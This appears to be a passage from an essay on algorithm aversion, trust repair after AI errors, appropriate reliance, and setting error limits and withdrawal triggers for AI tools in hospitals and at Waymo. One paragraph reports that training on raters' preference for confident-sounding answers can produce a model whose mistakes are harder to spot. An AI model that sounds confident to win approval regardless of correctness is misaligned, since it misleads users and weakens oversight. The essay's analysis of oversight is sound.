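Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people would still want control over a model if they could see how it worked. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed some of them charts of how the model used facts such as the temperature and the time of day. Being able to adjust the model's predictions raised the share of people who chose it from 51% to 74%. The charts made little difference, as 64% of people who saw them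 chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. They also showed the charts only once and didn't check whether anyone had studied them. In an earlier experiment, *Algorithm Aversion: Sensitivity to Interventions* (2020), people made better estimates after reading an explanation of how a model worked.

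In the bike experiment, the model's predictions were off by about 80 rentals on average. People who could adjust them freely were off by 100, those who could adjust them by up to 50 were off by 110, and those who couldn't adjust them were off by 128. Each group would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions unchanged. This was partly because people in the last two groups who chose not to use the model never saw its predictions. Everyone who could adjust freely saw them, which probably helped even those who didn't much like the model.

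### Does explaining a mistake restore trust?

A good explanation may help people forgive an error, but most of the recovery in trust seems to come from further good performance. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, asked 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds to imagine taking advice from a human or an AI over three rounds. For two-thirds of them, the recommended fund lost money in the second round. Half of those people then received an explanation that covered causes, such as a fall in biotech shares, and how to treat future advice. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

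| What happened in round two | Trust in round one | Trust in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Trust fell sharply after the loss, but by the third round it had risen above its earlier level. Between the second and third rounds, trust rose more among people who had received an explanation, and from this Han and Ko conclude that the explanation helped. But the two groups ended up only 0.02 points apart, so the group that received an explanation must have recovered more mainly because its trust had fallen further before it received the explanation.

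The recovery without an explanation fits the Vienna experiment, where people regained most of their trust after one good recommendation. In the 2026 apology experiments, a plain apology from an AI likewise did not restore reliance. Han and Ko also found no significant evidence that a loss hurt trust in the AI more than in the human adviser. But they measured opinions about imaginary investments, and people may react differently when they lose their own savings.

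The loss was also weak evidence that the adviser was bad, because sensible investments sometimes lose money. An explanation that pointed this out would be useful even if it didn't raise trust, because it could help people judge the next recommendation. Explaining away a real fault could restore just as much trust but leave users worse off.

### More reliance or better reliance?

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the measures reduced aversion with an effect size of 0.23. This means that a randomly chosen person who had received one of them would be more favourable to the algorithm than one who hadn't about 56% of the time. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55, for which the equivalent figure is about 65%.

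These results show how to get people to use algorithms more, which is good only if the algorithms work well. For example, Capogrosso and colleagues suggest testing whether people use an algorithm more when told how many others found it useful. That could also attract users to a bad algorithm. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people made more use of algorithms labelled as "learning". That label would be false on a medical program whose developer has locked it so that it doesn't change with use.

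A hypothetical chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users at first follow 60% of each. The table compares a change that makes users follow more answers of both kinds with one that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Users follow more of everything | 72 | 18 | 90 |
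| Users tell right from wrong better | 72 | 4 | 76 |

A company that measured only how often people followed the chatbot would choose the first measure, although the second is better for users.

Few measures have led people to rely on AI advice more appropriately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with an AI's advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the AI was unsure about, and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. Under some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

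Explanations can also backfire. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in an experiment that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so the paper suggests detecting such contradictions automatically and highlighting them for users.

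*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during a model's training often prefer ones that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. A developer who follows those ratings may end up with a model whose mistakes are harder to spot. Users would then complain less, which the developer could easily mistake for improvement.

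### Setting limits before launch

An organisation should decide how many errors it will accept before it sees any. The hospital team in Copenhagen began asking this question only after its program seemed to misdiagnose the first patient, when the shock of that mistake could influence the answer. The limit should depend on how much harm an error does:

highest acceptable error rate = benefit of a right answer ÷ (benefit of a right answer + harm of an error)

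An AI tool might save a doctor four minutes whenever it writes a correct note. If a harmless mistake loses her one minute overall, one correct note makes up for four with mistakes, so the tool is worth using until 80% of its notes contain such a mistake. If an invented allergy does as much harm as wasting 4,000 minutes, the limit is about one note in 1,000. A single limit for all errors would be much too strict for the first kind or much too loose for the second.

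The formula assumes that doctors never make such errors. If they sometimes record the wrong allergy too, the hospital should count only the harm that the tool adds. It should also check who bears that harm, which may fall on people who gain nothing from the system, like the construction workers in Waymo's case.

The organisation then has to measure the errors that nobody reports. Complaints miss more errors once users check less, so the hospital should have someone compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations. The recordings are needed because an invented allergy looks just like a real one in the notes. If careful checkers find no invented allergies in 3,000 notes, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

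Those 3,000 notes are evidence only about the version of the tool that wrote them. When the developer changes the model, the hospital should test it again and tell its doctors about the change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* recommends informing people of changes so they can adjust their expectations. The hospital can't count on doctors to notice a decline by themselves, as Peters and Scharlau's experiment showed.

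The new test should include the failures the developer says it has fixed, along with cases it has never seen. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company installed new software to prevent this. A test that covers only the old examples may show only that the developer has fixed those examples.

### Deciding when to withdraw a system

After California's ban in November 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides but kept its cars running on city streets, which shows how a company can scale back a system without shutting it down. It made sense for Waymo to stop freeway rides in other states too, because its cars there used the same software.

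Waymo could have stopped freeway service in October, weeks before the state acted, if it had decided after its June fix to do so if the failure returned, and if it had spotted the incidents as they happened. The public learned of the state's order only on November 17, six days after the department issued it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

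Deciding in advance what would trigger a withdrawal guards against the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA. It also protects a useful system from an overreaction to one widely shared video. Withdrawing a system too readily does the same harm as releasing it too late, because if the alternative is a worse human driver, more people will get hurt while the system is off the road.

For common errors, the trigger for withdrawing a tool has to allow for chance. If a hospital expects its checkers to find ten minor errors a month and withdraws the tool whenever they find more than ten, it will do so in about 42% of months even if the tool hasn't changed. A trigger of 16 errors would cause a false alarm in about one month in 20, and would still catch a doubling of the error rate within a month about 84% of the time. The trigger should rise with the number of notes, or the tool will seem to get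 worse merely because doctors use it more.

The hospital can't wait for 16 cases of an error that could kill someone. If the tool invents even one allergy after the developer claims to have fixed the problem, the hospital should stop it from filling in allergies, though it could go on drafting the rest of the note.
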